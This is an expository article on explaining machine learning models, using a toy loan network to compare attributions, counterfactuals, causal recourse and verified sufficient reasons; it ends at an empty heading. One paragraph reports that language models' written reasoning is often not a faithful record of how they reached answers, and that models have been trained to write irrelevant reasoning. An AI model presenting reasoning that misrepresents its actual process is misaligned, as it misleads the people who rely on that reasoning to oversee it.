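# Causal, executable and interactive explanations of machine learning models

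## What it means to explain a model and to check the explanation

A machine learning model is a function from inputs to outputs whose details come from data, not a programmer. Engineers choose its general form, such as a neural network with a given number of layers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Because nobody wrote the function itself, there is no author who can explain its answers. Jansen, Nolte and Steffen (2023), in *Explanation Paradigms Leveraging Analytic Intuition (ExPLAIn)*, contrast such systems with handwritten programs, which result from human deliberation. A trained system usually does well in situations that its examples covered, but its behaviour in new ones is largely uncontrolled.

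An explanation is a statement, an object or an exchange meant to help someone understand why a model behaves as it does. The field that produces these explanations is called explainable AI (XAI), and it has several audiences. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) lists developers who want to debug the system, users who want to know whether to trust it, people who want fair treatment from it, and regulators who want accountability. An explanation that helps a developer may be useless to someone whose loan application was rejected.

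### A loan network and one refusal

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the differences between kinds of explanation easier to see. It decides on loans from two numbers in the same unit, an applicant's income x1 and debt x2. Its two hidden units, the intermediate values between input and output, both use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero:

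- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − 2)
- score s = h1 − h2

The network approves a loan when the score s is at least 1. Applicant A has an income of 3 and a debt of 2.5, so both hidden units equal 0.5, the score is 0, and the network refuses the loan.

The most common kind of explanation for such a refusal is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. The simplest version is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input changes a little. At A's position the gradient is +1 for income and −2 for debt. Debt counts double because more of it both lowers h1 and raises h2.

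A can learn from these two numbers that more income or less debt would help, and that a small cut in debt would raise the score twice as much as an equal rise in income. But the numbers don't include the threshold of 1, so A cannot tell how far short the application fell. A also cannot tell over what range the slopes hold. If A cut the debt to 1.5, A would predict a score of 2 from the slope of −2, but the network gives 1.5, because h2 stays at zero once debt falls below 2, which halves the slope.

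For some applicants the gradient is misleading as well as incomplete. If an applicant has an income of 2 and the same debt of 2.5, h1 is zero and stays zero under small changes, so the gradient for income is 0. An income of 4 would bring approval, but the gradient would naturally lead a reader to conclude that income does not matter to this application.

### Attribution methods in general use

The two best-known attribution methods are meant to improve on a bare slope. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single input. The program makes many variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a formula to the results, usually a short linear one, giving more weight to the closer variations. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. Very close to A, a plain linear fit would give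 +1 and −2. A wider neighbourhood would include places where h1 or h2 switches off, and the coefficients would blend several slopes. The user or the software has to choose how wide the neighbourhood is.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team. One starts from a reference input, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the output moves at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average movement over all possible orders of switching. With two features there are only two orders, so the value for income is

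½ × [(s with A's income only − s at the reference) + (s with both − s with A's debt only)].

With p features, there are 2^p combinations to consider. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that exact computation is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known for all cases. Commonly used software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. An efficient exact algorithm does exist for decision trees under a particular way of treating absent features.

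The choice of reference input matters a great deal. For A, if the reference is a person with no income and no debt, whose score is 0, the four scores in the formula are 3, 0, 0 and −0.5, and income receives +1.75. If the reference is instead a successful applicant with income 4 and debt 1, who scores 3, income receives −1.

| Attribution for applicant A | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −2 |
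| Shapley value, reference: income 0, debt 0 | +1.75 | −1.75 |
| Shapley value, reference: income 4, debt 1 | −1 | −2 |

All three rows are correct, but each compares A with a different reference. A's income counts in A's favour when compared with no income, but against A when compared with the successful applicant's income. An explanation that reported only "income: +1.75" would omit the comparison on which the number depends. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of this kind depends on a choice of reference, neighbourhood, path or rule for absent features, and they want researchers to report that choice along with the scores. They also warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect, because most methods compute associations relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, and these support causal claims only under assumptions that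 researchers rarely state.

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. On a credit-risk task in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Attributions can also be manipulated. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which an adversary produces almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction.

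### Three questions beyond attribution

Several lines of research try to give people explanations that are more reliable than a list of scores. Much of this work can be grouped by the question a person wants answered. This grouping is convenient but not standard, and some methods fit in two groups.

A causal explanation identifies what would change a model's output. Yao borrows from the philosophy of science the idea that X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability. Manipulation is easy with a trained model, since anyone with access can change an input and run the model again. For example, raising A's income to 4 without changing the debt gets the loan approved. An engineer can also change values inside the model. Forcing h2 to zero while keeping A's inputs the same raises the score only to 0.5, so the extra penalty on debts above 2 is not enough by itself to account for the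 refusal.

An executable explanation is one that a person can run on new inputs in place of the original model, such as a decision tree, a short program or an automaton (a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads its input). It is a surrogate, a simpler model built to reproduce the behaviour of another. Vidal and Ferry distinguish surrogates that agree with the original on a finite set of inputs from those that reproduce it exactly over a whole region. LIME's local formula is also an approximate surrogate.

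*What may I ask next?* An interactive explanation is an exchange. A might ask what happens if the debt falls to 2, then ask whether the answer would still hold if income dropped, and then correct a figure that the bank has wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by about fifty researchers, cites a review by Hoffman of 34 XAI systems. In that review, interactive adaptation contributed most to users' sense-making but was the approach the systems used least.

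### What there is to check

Verifiability is how far a claim can be checked. People often speak of "verifying" or "trusting" an AI system without saying which claim they mean, and they could mean at least three kinds.

The first thing to check is whether the explanation is true of the model. For example, anyone can test the claim "Near A, each unit of debt lowers the score by two points" by lowering the debt to 2.4 and seeing the score go from 0 to 0.2. The second is whether the model has some general property, for instance that more income never lowers anybody's score. Test runs can't establish this, because there are infinitely many possible applicants. For the loan network the formulas are enough, since income enters only h1 and h1 counts in the applicant's favour. For larger networks researchers use a neural network verifier, a program that either proves a property for every input in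 a region or returns a counterexample, though it sometimes fails to decide. The third is whether a single output was right, such as the refusal of A. That depends on whether A would have repaid, or on what the bank's lending policy requires, and can't be settled by understanding h1 and h2.

A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports experiments in which simple linear surrogates closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the real quantity less accurately than the network did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. An output can also be checked without an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen, which doctors prescribed safely for decades on the basis of clinical trials, although its mechanism was not fully understood. They propose having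 experts verify the outputs of AI systems instead of trying to explain black boxes to end users. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a decision maker mainly when they make the answer easier to verify.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

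Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and it often reads like a derivation. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that this text is not a reliable record of the process behind the answer. Researchers have even trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately.

A third property of an explanation is its usefulness, meaning whether people who have it do a stated task better than people who don't. Better performance does not show that an explanation is faithful, as a counterexample from Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates. In it, a system highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon become suspicious of the punctuation and reject those answers, so they make better decisions, even though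 the highlights never describe the model's reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot be used to measure an explanation's faithfulness, because people who could tell whether the explanation was true of the model would not have needed it. When the explanation is a surrogate, one can measure its fidelity, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which it gives the same output as the model. But a surrogate with high fidelity can still be unfaithful. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a surrogate that uses race could match most of the model's predictions. A defendant would then hear that the model relied on race when it did not.

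*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses another criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. This differs from usefulness because the observer must predict what the model will output, even when it is wrong, rather than find the right answer. Tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

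None of these measures captures how much work a reader must do to understand an explanation. Semantic complexity is a working term for the amount of meaning the reader must handle, counted in the variables, predicates, rules and steps used to state the explanation. There are ways to measure it, but none is standard. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) shows why some such notion is needed. It scores explanations by how well one can rebuild predictions from them, and acknowledges that a method that scattered its content over forty features would score well but be useless to a practitioner.

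### Explanations as checkable as an error trace

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software or hardware meets its specification. Jansen and colleagues want to apply them to machine learning. Their ExPLAIn programme, a theme of the *International Journal on Software Tools for Technology Transfer* (STTT), invites work that reveals and then confirms hidden properties of black-box systems, or that puts safeguards around these systems to enforce vital properties.

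The programme compares explanations with error traces. When a formal tool finds a fault in a program, it can return the steps that lead to the fault, and an engineer can replay them and watch the program fail. The theme's page, STTT's *Explanation Paradigms Leveraging Analytic Intuition (ExPLAIn)*, observes that such explanations "can readily be validated". Typical explanations of neural networks, by contrast, serve as "indications that nothing has radically gone wrong", for example that an image classifier used the relevant part of the picture. The explanation "With an income of 4 you would have got the loan" can be checked like an error trace, because one run of the network confirms or refutes it.

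The programme's editors acknowledge that formal methods have not solved all of this. Explanations of why a verification succeeded are less common than explanations of why it failed, and many of the underlying problems are computationally hard or even undecidable. One approach the editors favour is to transform an opaque model into a readable one that behaves in exactly the same way. The first collection of papers includes a method that merges a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, into a single decision diagram.

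### If the surrogate were perfect

One argument holds that this approach cannot work. Rudin gave an early version of it, writing that "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that was completely faithful to the original model would equal it, and the original would be unnecessary. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it on any case.

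Afroogh and colleagues turn this into a formal dilemma, which they call the proxy model paradox and compare to Russell's paradox in set theory. Let M1 be the black box and M2 the surrogate meant to explain it. If M2 is complete and faithful, M1 is no longer a black box, and explaining one model by another is superfluous. If M2 is incomplete or unfaithful, its relation to M1 is itself opaque, and a third model, M3, must explain that relation. Either M3 succeeds completely, which again makes explaining one model by another superfluous, or it requires an M4, and so on without end.

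The first half of the dilemma assumes that two models that compute the same function must be equally easy to read. They need not be. The loan network's decisions come out identically, for every applicant, under this rule:

- If debt is at most 2, approve when income is at least debt + 1.
- If debt is above 2, approve when income is at least twice the debt, minus 1.

Applicant A falls under the second line, needs an income of 4 and has 3. The rule is exact, and A can apply it without having heard of a hidden unit. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) derive such exact rules systematically for networks built from ReLU units. They convert the network into a tree-like structure that tests one linear condition after another and ends in a linear formula for the output, and they prove that the result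 equals the network on every input. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) shows the structure for the function |x1 − x2|, which needs only one test, whether x1 is at least x2. Unlike the network, whose units work in parallel, the new form is sequential, and a person can follow it. The explanation has succeeded if the network is then no longer a black box. The glossary of Afroogh and colleagues allows for this, since it counts a model as interpretable when its transparency is "immediate or achieved".

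They could reply that their formal definition of faithfulness requires the internal process of M2 to resemble that of M1, and the two-line rule contains no trace of h1 or h2. By that definition the rule is unfaithful, however exactly its decisions match the network's. This matters to an engineer who wants to repair h2, but hardly at all to A. The rule still does not start the regress, because a proof connects it to the network, and a reader can check that proof without a third model. Not every partial explanation starts the regress either, since a claim about a single change to A's income can be checked with one run of M1.

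Rudin's practical worry still applies wherever a surrogate is approximate and nobody knows where its errors lie. She recommends using an interpretable model from the outset, though this can reduce accuracy slightly. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable additive model. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and a perfect score is 1. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing.

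The more serious problem for exact surrogates is their size. The structures of Schlüter and colleagues grow exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case, and Jansen and colleagues accept that a decision tree is comprehensible only if it is not prohibitively large and each question in it makes sense on its own. Afroogh and colleagues describe a second paradox, which fits this problem better than the logical one, that deep explanations are faithful but overwhelm their readers, while superficial ones are readable but untrue. This conflict does not arise for the loan network, but it very probably does for a network with millions of units. One then has to settle for requiring exact agreement only on plausible inputs, as Vidal and Ferry suggest.

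## Counterfactuals, actual causes and recourse for single decisions

An exact surrogate for a large network may be too big to read, but someone refused a loan rarely needs one. Applicant A wants to understand a single refusal, and a short conditional sentence explains much of it. The network would have approved the loan if A's income had been 4 instead of 3, or if A's debt had been 2 instead of 2.5. Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, a change to the input that would have changed the output.

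Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, in mind. They argued that it is extremely hard to explain the internal state of a model with millions of variables to a layperson. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depended on outside facts, so the reader has to understand just one or two familiar variables.

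### Searching for the nearest approved applicant

Training a network means adjusting its weights while the data stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues reverse this: they fix the weights and adjust the input. Given an applicant x, a network f and a desired output y′, a program looks for the new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the desired output, d is the distance between the new input x′ and the real applicant, and λ sets the balance between them. When λ is small, the solution can stay closer to the applicant but miss the desired output, so the program solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough.

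For A the target is a score of 1. Let d be the absolute change in income plus the absolute change in debt. With λ = 1 the best compromise is a debt of 2.125, which gives a score of 0.75, so A is still refused. With λ = 10 the debt is 2.0125 and the score is 0.975, and as λ grows further the debt approaches 2. Income stays at 3 throughout, because changing debt by one unit moves the score twice as far as changing income by one unit and adds the same amount to d.

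A different distance measure gives a different explanation. Straight-line distance favours small changes to every feature, and would tell A about an income of 3.2 combined with a debt of 2.1. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum of absolute changes, which tends to leave most features alone. They also divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the median, so that a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Suppose this deviation is 2 for incomes and 0.5 for debts. Then the income rise of 1 counts as 0.5 and the debt cut of 0.5 counts as 1, so A is told about income instead.

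If incomes vary exactly twice as much as debts, the two changes tie, as does every point on the line between them, such as an income of 3.5 with a debt of 2.25. A single refusal can therefore have infinitely many equally good counterfactuals, and whoever runs the search chooses which ones A sees. Wachter and colleagues suggest showing several diverse counterfactuals, because a single one may require changing something the person cannot change, even though another change would have worked. A program can collect them by starting the search from different random points.

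### A grade average of 8.4

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" reports experiments that produced changes nobody could make. A small network with 941 weights predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For each of five students, a search then looked for the nearest input with an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, the search returned races of 0.9 and −0.3. When race was forced to be 0 or 1, the search returned a previous grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another.

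The rescaled absolute distance removed the absurd grades. One black student with an exam score of 28 would have received an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been of a different race. This counterfactual is useless as advice, but it shows that the network's prediction for this student depended on race.

The same kind of search also produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that people can barely see but that change a classifier's answer completely. Wachter and colleagues note that the altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual must come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input.

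### Causes in the network and causes in A's life

An income of 4 with a debt of 2.5 is a perfectly possible case. But the search treats income and debt as two dials that A can turn separately, and in life they may move together. A structural causal model describes such dependence. It is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its causes. Some of the causes are background variables, whose values come from outside the model. A model of A's finances might be:

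- income = u1
- debt = 4 − 0.5 × income + u2

The terms u1 and u2 stand for all other influences, such as an illness or a gift from a relative. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign in these equations to an assignment in a programming language, so a change in income changes the debt, but paying off the debt does not change income.

An intervention sets a variable to a value by force and lets everything that depends on it follow. Its notation is the do-operator: do(income = 3.5) deletes the equation for income, puts 3.5 in its place and leaves the equation for debt alone. To find out what an intervention would have meant for one particular person takes three steps, which Hardt and Recht give under their usual names in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021):

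1. Abduction: infer the background from what happened. A has an income of 3 and a debt of 2.5, so u1 = 3 and u2 = 0.
2. Action: carry out the intervention, here do(income = 3.5).
3. Prediction: compute the other variables with the inferred background. A's debt becomes 4 − 1.75 + 0 = 2.25.

At an income of 3.5 and a debt of 2.25, the network's score is exactly 1 and A gets the loan. Raising income by half a unit is enough, whereas the first counterfactual raised it by a whole unit.

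The first step matters because applicants with the same income can have different backgrounds. Applicant B also has an income of 3 but owes 3, so B's u2 is 0.5. Raising B's income to 3.5 lowers the debt only to 2.75 and gives a score of 0, which isn't enough for the loan. B needs an income of 4. A bank that assumed the same background for everyone would tell B that an income of 3.5 was enough and then refuse the loan.

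The network is itself a structural causal model. The bank has its equations, and researchers can intervene on its hidden units as well as its inputs. The debt equation, however, is a claim about A's life, which inspecting the network cannot confirm. The statement "The network approves an income of 4 with a debt of 2.5" depends only on the network, while "Raise your income by half a unit and you will get the loan" also depends on the debt equation.

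### Recourse

Algorithmic recourse is the process by which a person reverses an unfavourable automated decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that people who want recourse need the set of interventions that takes the least effort, rather than the nearest input that would be approved. In their example, a bank lends when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings, which is enough to get the loan.

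Here the causal model only reduces the effort the advice requires, but it can also show that the advice fails. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, rice farmers following a counterfactual would move their paddy uphill for a better yield, but higher ground is colder, and the predicted yield may not change at all. They prove that changing exactly the features that differ in a counterfactual is in general guaranteed to produce the counterfactual input only if nothing else depends on those features.

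The loan network shows how much can depend on one equation. Suppose that when A's income rises, A's debt might fall by half that amount, stay the same, or grow by half that amount because people who earn more also borrow more.

| If A's income rises, A's debt … | Income raised to 3.5 | Income raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| falls by half the rise | score 1, approved | score 2, approved |
| stays at 2.5 | score 0.5, refused | score 1, approved |
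| grows by half the rise | score 0, refused | score 0, refused |

In the last row, no rise in income will get A the loan, because the growing debt cancels it exactly. The counterfactual "income 4, debt 2.5" remains true of the network in all three rows.

Recourse methods also need to specify more carefully what people can change. Karimi and colleagues distinguish fixed features, such as race, from those a person can act on, such as a bank balance, and those that change only through something else. A person cannot set their credit score directly, for example, but it may rise when their savings do. It also matters whether an action replaces an existing mechanism or adds to it. Borrowing from family to increase a bank balance adds to the existing mechanism, because the person goes on saving out of salary. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) addresses how such constraints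 vary from person to person.

Karimi and colleagues ran a test on real records from a German credit data set. One applicant, a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938, was classified as a risk. The nearest counterfactual was the same man aged 38. The easiest interventions were to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort than waiting until he was 38. Across 50 rejected applicants, actions based on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the easiest interventions when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

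These percentages depend on causal equations that came from linear regressions on the same data set, and the comparison takes those equations as true. The paper also proves that, given the right causal model, its method never requires more effort than following a counterfactual that achieves the desired outcome. The experiment therefore measures how much effort the method saves if the equations are correct. It doesn't test whether they are, and no applicant tried the advice.

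### What brought the refusal about

A might also ask which facts caused the refusal. The obvious test, familiar from law, is whether the outcome would have occurred but for the fact. By this test, A's income and debt were both causes, because either a higher income or a lower debt would have brought approval.

The test breaks down when a second cause is waiting in reserve. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repeats a standard case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Had she not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause was designed for such cases. In its 2015 form it has three conditions:

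- The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
- Had the candidate been different, the outcome would not have happened, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

Under the second condition, Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking and Billy's is not. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we can hold "Billy's rock hits" at "no" and remove Suzy's throw, and the bottle survives. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle still breaks, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The original 2001 definition also allowed other variables to be set to values they had not actually had, and it needed a further condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Counterexamples to that definition and to a 2005 revision led Halpern to the simpler rule.

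Loan decisions can have the same structure. Suppose the bank also requires proof of address, and A has none. Neither a higher income nor proof of address would have been enough alone to get the loan, so neither the low income nor the missing document passes the but-for test. Under Halpern's definition, the two together are an actual cause of the refusal, and each is part of it. A fact's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of facts in the smallest such cause it belongs to, counting any other facts that have to be held fixed. A's low income has a responsibility of 1 in the original case and ½ in this one.

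Halpern knows of no way to show that any definition of actual cause is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. What counts as an actual cause also depends on the variables chosen for the model. As *Causes and Explanations* points out, oxygen cannot be a cause of a forest fire in a model that has no variable for oxygen.

### Explaining predictions about hospital cases and traffic fines

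*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) applies actual causation to models that predict how an ongoing process, such as a patient's treatment, will end. The input is a sequence of events, and each event may depend on earlier ones, so changing one event while keeping the later ones can produce a history that could never occur.

AC4PM has no causal model of the process, so it uses past cases and 100 cases similar to the one in question, which a neural network trained on past cases generates. The tool runs the monitor on all of these. For each case whose prediction differs from the original, it finds the shortest opening stretch after which the data contain only the new prediction. The events in this stretch that differ from the original case are a candidate cause, which the tool discards if a smaller set also changes the prediction. An event scores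 higher when fewer other events have to change with it.

The researchers compared AC4PM with LIME and SHAP on 22 data sets from nine real event logs, using two classifiers, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They measured an explanation's size by adding events in order of importance until every case in the data that shared those events received the same prediction. This is weaker than proving that the events determine the prediction for all possible cases.

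| Result | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| AC4PM's explanation smaller than LIME's | 21 of 22 data sets | 19 of 22 |
| SHAP finished without running out of memory | 10 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| AC4PM's explanation smaller than SHAP's, where SHAP finished | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Yaacov and colleagues describe AC4PM's explanations as consistently smaller than those of LIME and SHAP. Their results support this for LIME but not for SHAP, whose explanations were more often smaller than AC4PM's for XGBoost. AC4PM's clearest advantage over SHAP was that it finished on every data set. On one log with an average of 152 events per case, AC4PM's explanations for the neural network covered 2% of the events, compared with 24% for LIME, but each took about nine and a half minutes to compute, compared with half a minute for LIME. AC4PM's explanations were also more stable from run to run than LIME's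 for the neural network, though LIME's were slightly more stable for XGBoost.

A more basic difficulty is that the algorithm never holds variables at their actual values, although the paper's case for actual causation rests partly on examples like Suzy and Billy's, which require it. The algorithm avoids this because holding a later event fixed might create an impossible history. It computes something closer to a but-for test on groups of events. The explanations may also be small partly because the data are sparse. In one log, 577 cases follow 576 different sequences, so a few events can pick out a case almost uniquely and then trivially "fix" its prediction. The researchers leave comparing the explanations with known true causes to future work.

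### Does explanation require the true causal model?

The true causal model was unavailable for AC4PM, as it is for almost every method. Opinions differ on how much this matters. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, report Judea Pearl's view that explanation requires a causal model of the environment. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, hold that the explanations people ask of AI need at most the causal relations among a given model's variables.

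*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) defends the stronger view with two theorems. It divides what people want explained into six questions. Two concern the data (what explains their distribution, and what factors generated them), two concern the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two concern decisions (why this one was made, and why it would have differed with another input). The sufficiency theorem is that the true structural causal model is enough to answer all six accurately and completely. The necessity theorem is that using any model that differs from the true one, in an equation or in the distribution of its background variables, leads to a wrong answer to at least one question.

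Both proofs follow largely from the definitions. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true model predicts, so the true model is sufficient almost by definition. The proof adds only the standard fact that such a model determines every observation, intervention and counterfactual. The necessity proof explicitly assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Given that assumption and the definition, it follows immediately that a wrong model answers at least one question incorrectly.

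The assumption can also cause problems. Suppose somebody rewrites A's debt equation as debt = 4 − 0.5 × income + 2v, where v is half of u2. The equation and the distribution of the background variable both change, but the two models still give the same debt for every applicant under every intervention. They count as disagreeing only if the answer includes the unit of an unobservable quantity.

Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and replies that the true causal model is an ideal that researchers approximate without ever having it. In this respect it resembles the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier possible in principle. The comparison is only partly successful, because anyone can count a classifier's mistakes on fresh examples without knowing the Bayes optimal one, but no data set records what A's debt would have been, at the same moment, with a different income.

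The theorems also conflate the two sets of causes in the loan example, although Karimi distinguishes the model's causal structure from the world's elsewhere in the paper. If A asks why the network refused, the true model is the network itself, which the bank has. Economists who disagreed completely about the debt equation would still agree on every output, so Mittelstadt and colleagues' modest view seems right here. If A asks what to do next, the answer needs the debt equation, and Karimi's case is strong.

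That equation is hard to obtain. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes observation, intervention and counterfactual reasoning as three rungs of a ladder, each requiring more data or assumptions than the one below. Suppose a bank's records show that people with higher incomes owe less. Higher incomes may reduce debts, as in the top row of the recourse table. But debts may instead hold back incomes, or illness may both lower incomes and raise debts. In either case, a pay rise could leave A's debt at 2.5. As Karimi acknowledges, even unlimited records of this kind often cannot establish the direction of causation, and hidden common causes make the problem harder.

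Recourse is still possible when the causal model is uncertain. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the problem probabilistically, and Karimi recommends using partial models and checking how much the answer changes when the model changes. Sometimes it is enough to compare the options across the rows of the table. Advising A to raise income to 3.5 works in one row, and advising 4 works in two. Paying the debt down to 2 works in all three, because a smaller debt doesn't reduce A's income in any of them. If A can afford it, the bank can recommend this without knowing which row is true.

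### What A can check with one query

A can test the original counterfactual, an income of 4 with a debt of 2.5, by running the network once, without a causal model and without trusting whoever produced the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out with this kind of use in mind, because they wanted people to be able to check their data for errors that affected a decision. If A owes 2 and the bank has recorded 2.5, A can see from the debt counterfactual that correcting the record will reverse the decision, regardless of how debts respond to incomes.

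A single query does not prove that the change is the smallest possible. A second query, at an income of 3.9, returns a score of 0.9 and a refusal, which suggests that the income figure could not be much lower. Ruling out every closer combination of income and debt requires searching a whole region, either from the formulas or with a neural network verifier. The query also does not bind the bank, which may have retrained the network by the time A has found a better job.

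According to Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute is evidence that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves the attribute unchanged is not evidence that it was irrelevant. In the law school experiment, the final explanations for the white students mentioned only exam scores, while those for the black students, produced from the same network, also changed race. A white student could easily have concluded, wrongly, that race played no part in the predictions. To find out whether a lender discriminates systematically, Wachter and colleagues recommend statistics on a large number of decisions over explanations of individual ones.

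## Input features that provably fix a decision

A counterfactual gives A a change that would have reversed the refusal. A might also ask which facts were enough to settle the decision, whatever else the application contained. If the debt alone settled it, a raise would not help. Such a set of facts is called a sufficient reason, or an abductive explanation. It is a set of input features whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take within a stated range.

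Formally, let x be the input, f the model and D the set of inputs under consideration. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

f(z) = f(x) for every z in D that has the same values as x on the features in S.

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, because fixing every feature leaves x as the only possible input, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. It is smallest, or cardinally minimal, if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

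### Freeing one feature at a time

The basic algorithm begins with every feature fixed at its actual value and then goes through them in some order. For each feature, it does the following:

1. Let the feature vary over its range, together with any features that are already free.
2. Ask a neural network verifier whether any input in that region gets a different output.
3. If the verifier proves that none does, leave the feature free. If it finds one, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.

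Suppose that incomes and debts can both range from 0 to 5. The verifier first holds A's debt at 2.5 and lets the income vary. An income of 4 brings approval, so income stays in the explanation. The verifier then holds the income at 3 and lets the debt vary. A debt of 2 brings approval, so debt stays too. Neither feature alone guarantees the refusal, so A's only sufficient reason is the entire application. This explanation is correct, but A learns nothing new from it. The two counterexamples are more useful, and they are the counterfactuals A already had.

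Now suppose that incomes can only go up to 3.5. With a debt of 2.5, h2 is 0.5 and h1 is at most 1, so the score is at most 0.5 and the network refuses every applicant. The debt alone now fixes the refusal, although only the range has changed. If A hears "your debt settled it" without the range and then finds a job that pays 4, the explanation will turn out to be false. The guarantee holds only for the stated range, so the explanation must include it.

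A could refute such a claim by running the network once with income set to 4. Confirming it requires a proof, and A has to either trust the verifier or check the proof.

### Why the order matters

In the earlier example, the bank also requires proof of address, which A doesn't have. When incomes and debts range from 0 to 5, the missing document is a sufficient reason for the refusal, and so is the combination of A's income and debt.

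The algorithm finds one or the other depending on which features it frees first. If it starts with the document, the income and debt still guarantee a refusal, so the document stays free. Both numbers then have to stay fixed, and the result has two features. If it frees the income and debt first, only the document stays fixed. Both results are minimal, since neither contains a superfluous feature, but only the second is the smallest. Freeing one feature at a time doesn't show whether a completely different set would be smaller.

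The usual remedy is to start by freeing the features that affect the output least, because more of them can vary before the output changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) compared orderings on a small network that classifies traffic signs. The ordering from VeriX, a 2022 tool that frees pixels one by one, left 737 pixels in the average explanation, while one of the paper's own orderings left 352.

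### The cost of a proof

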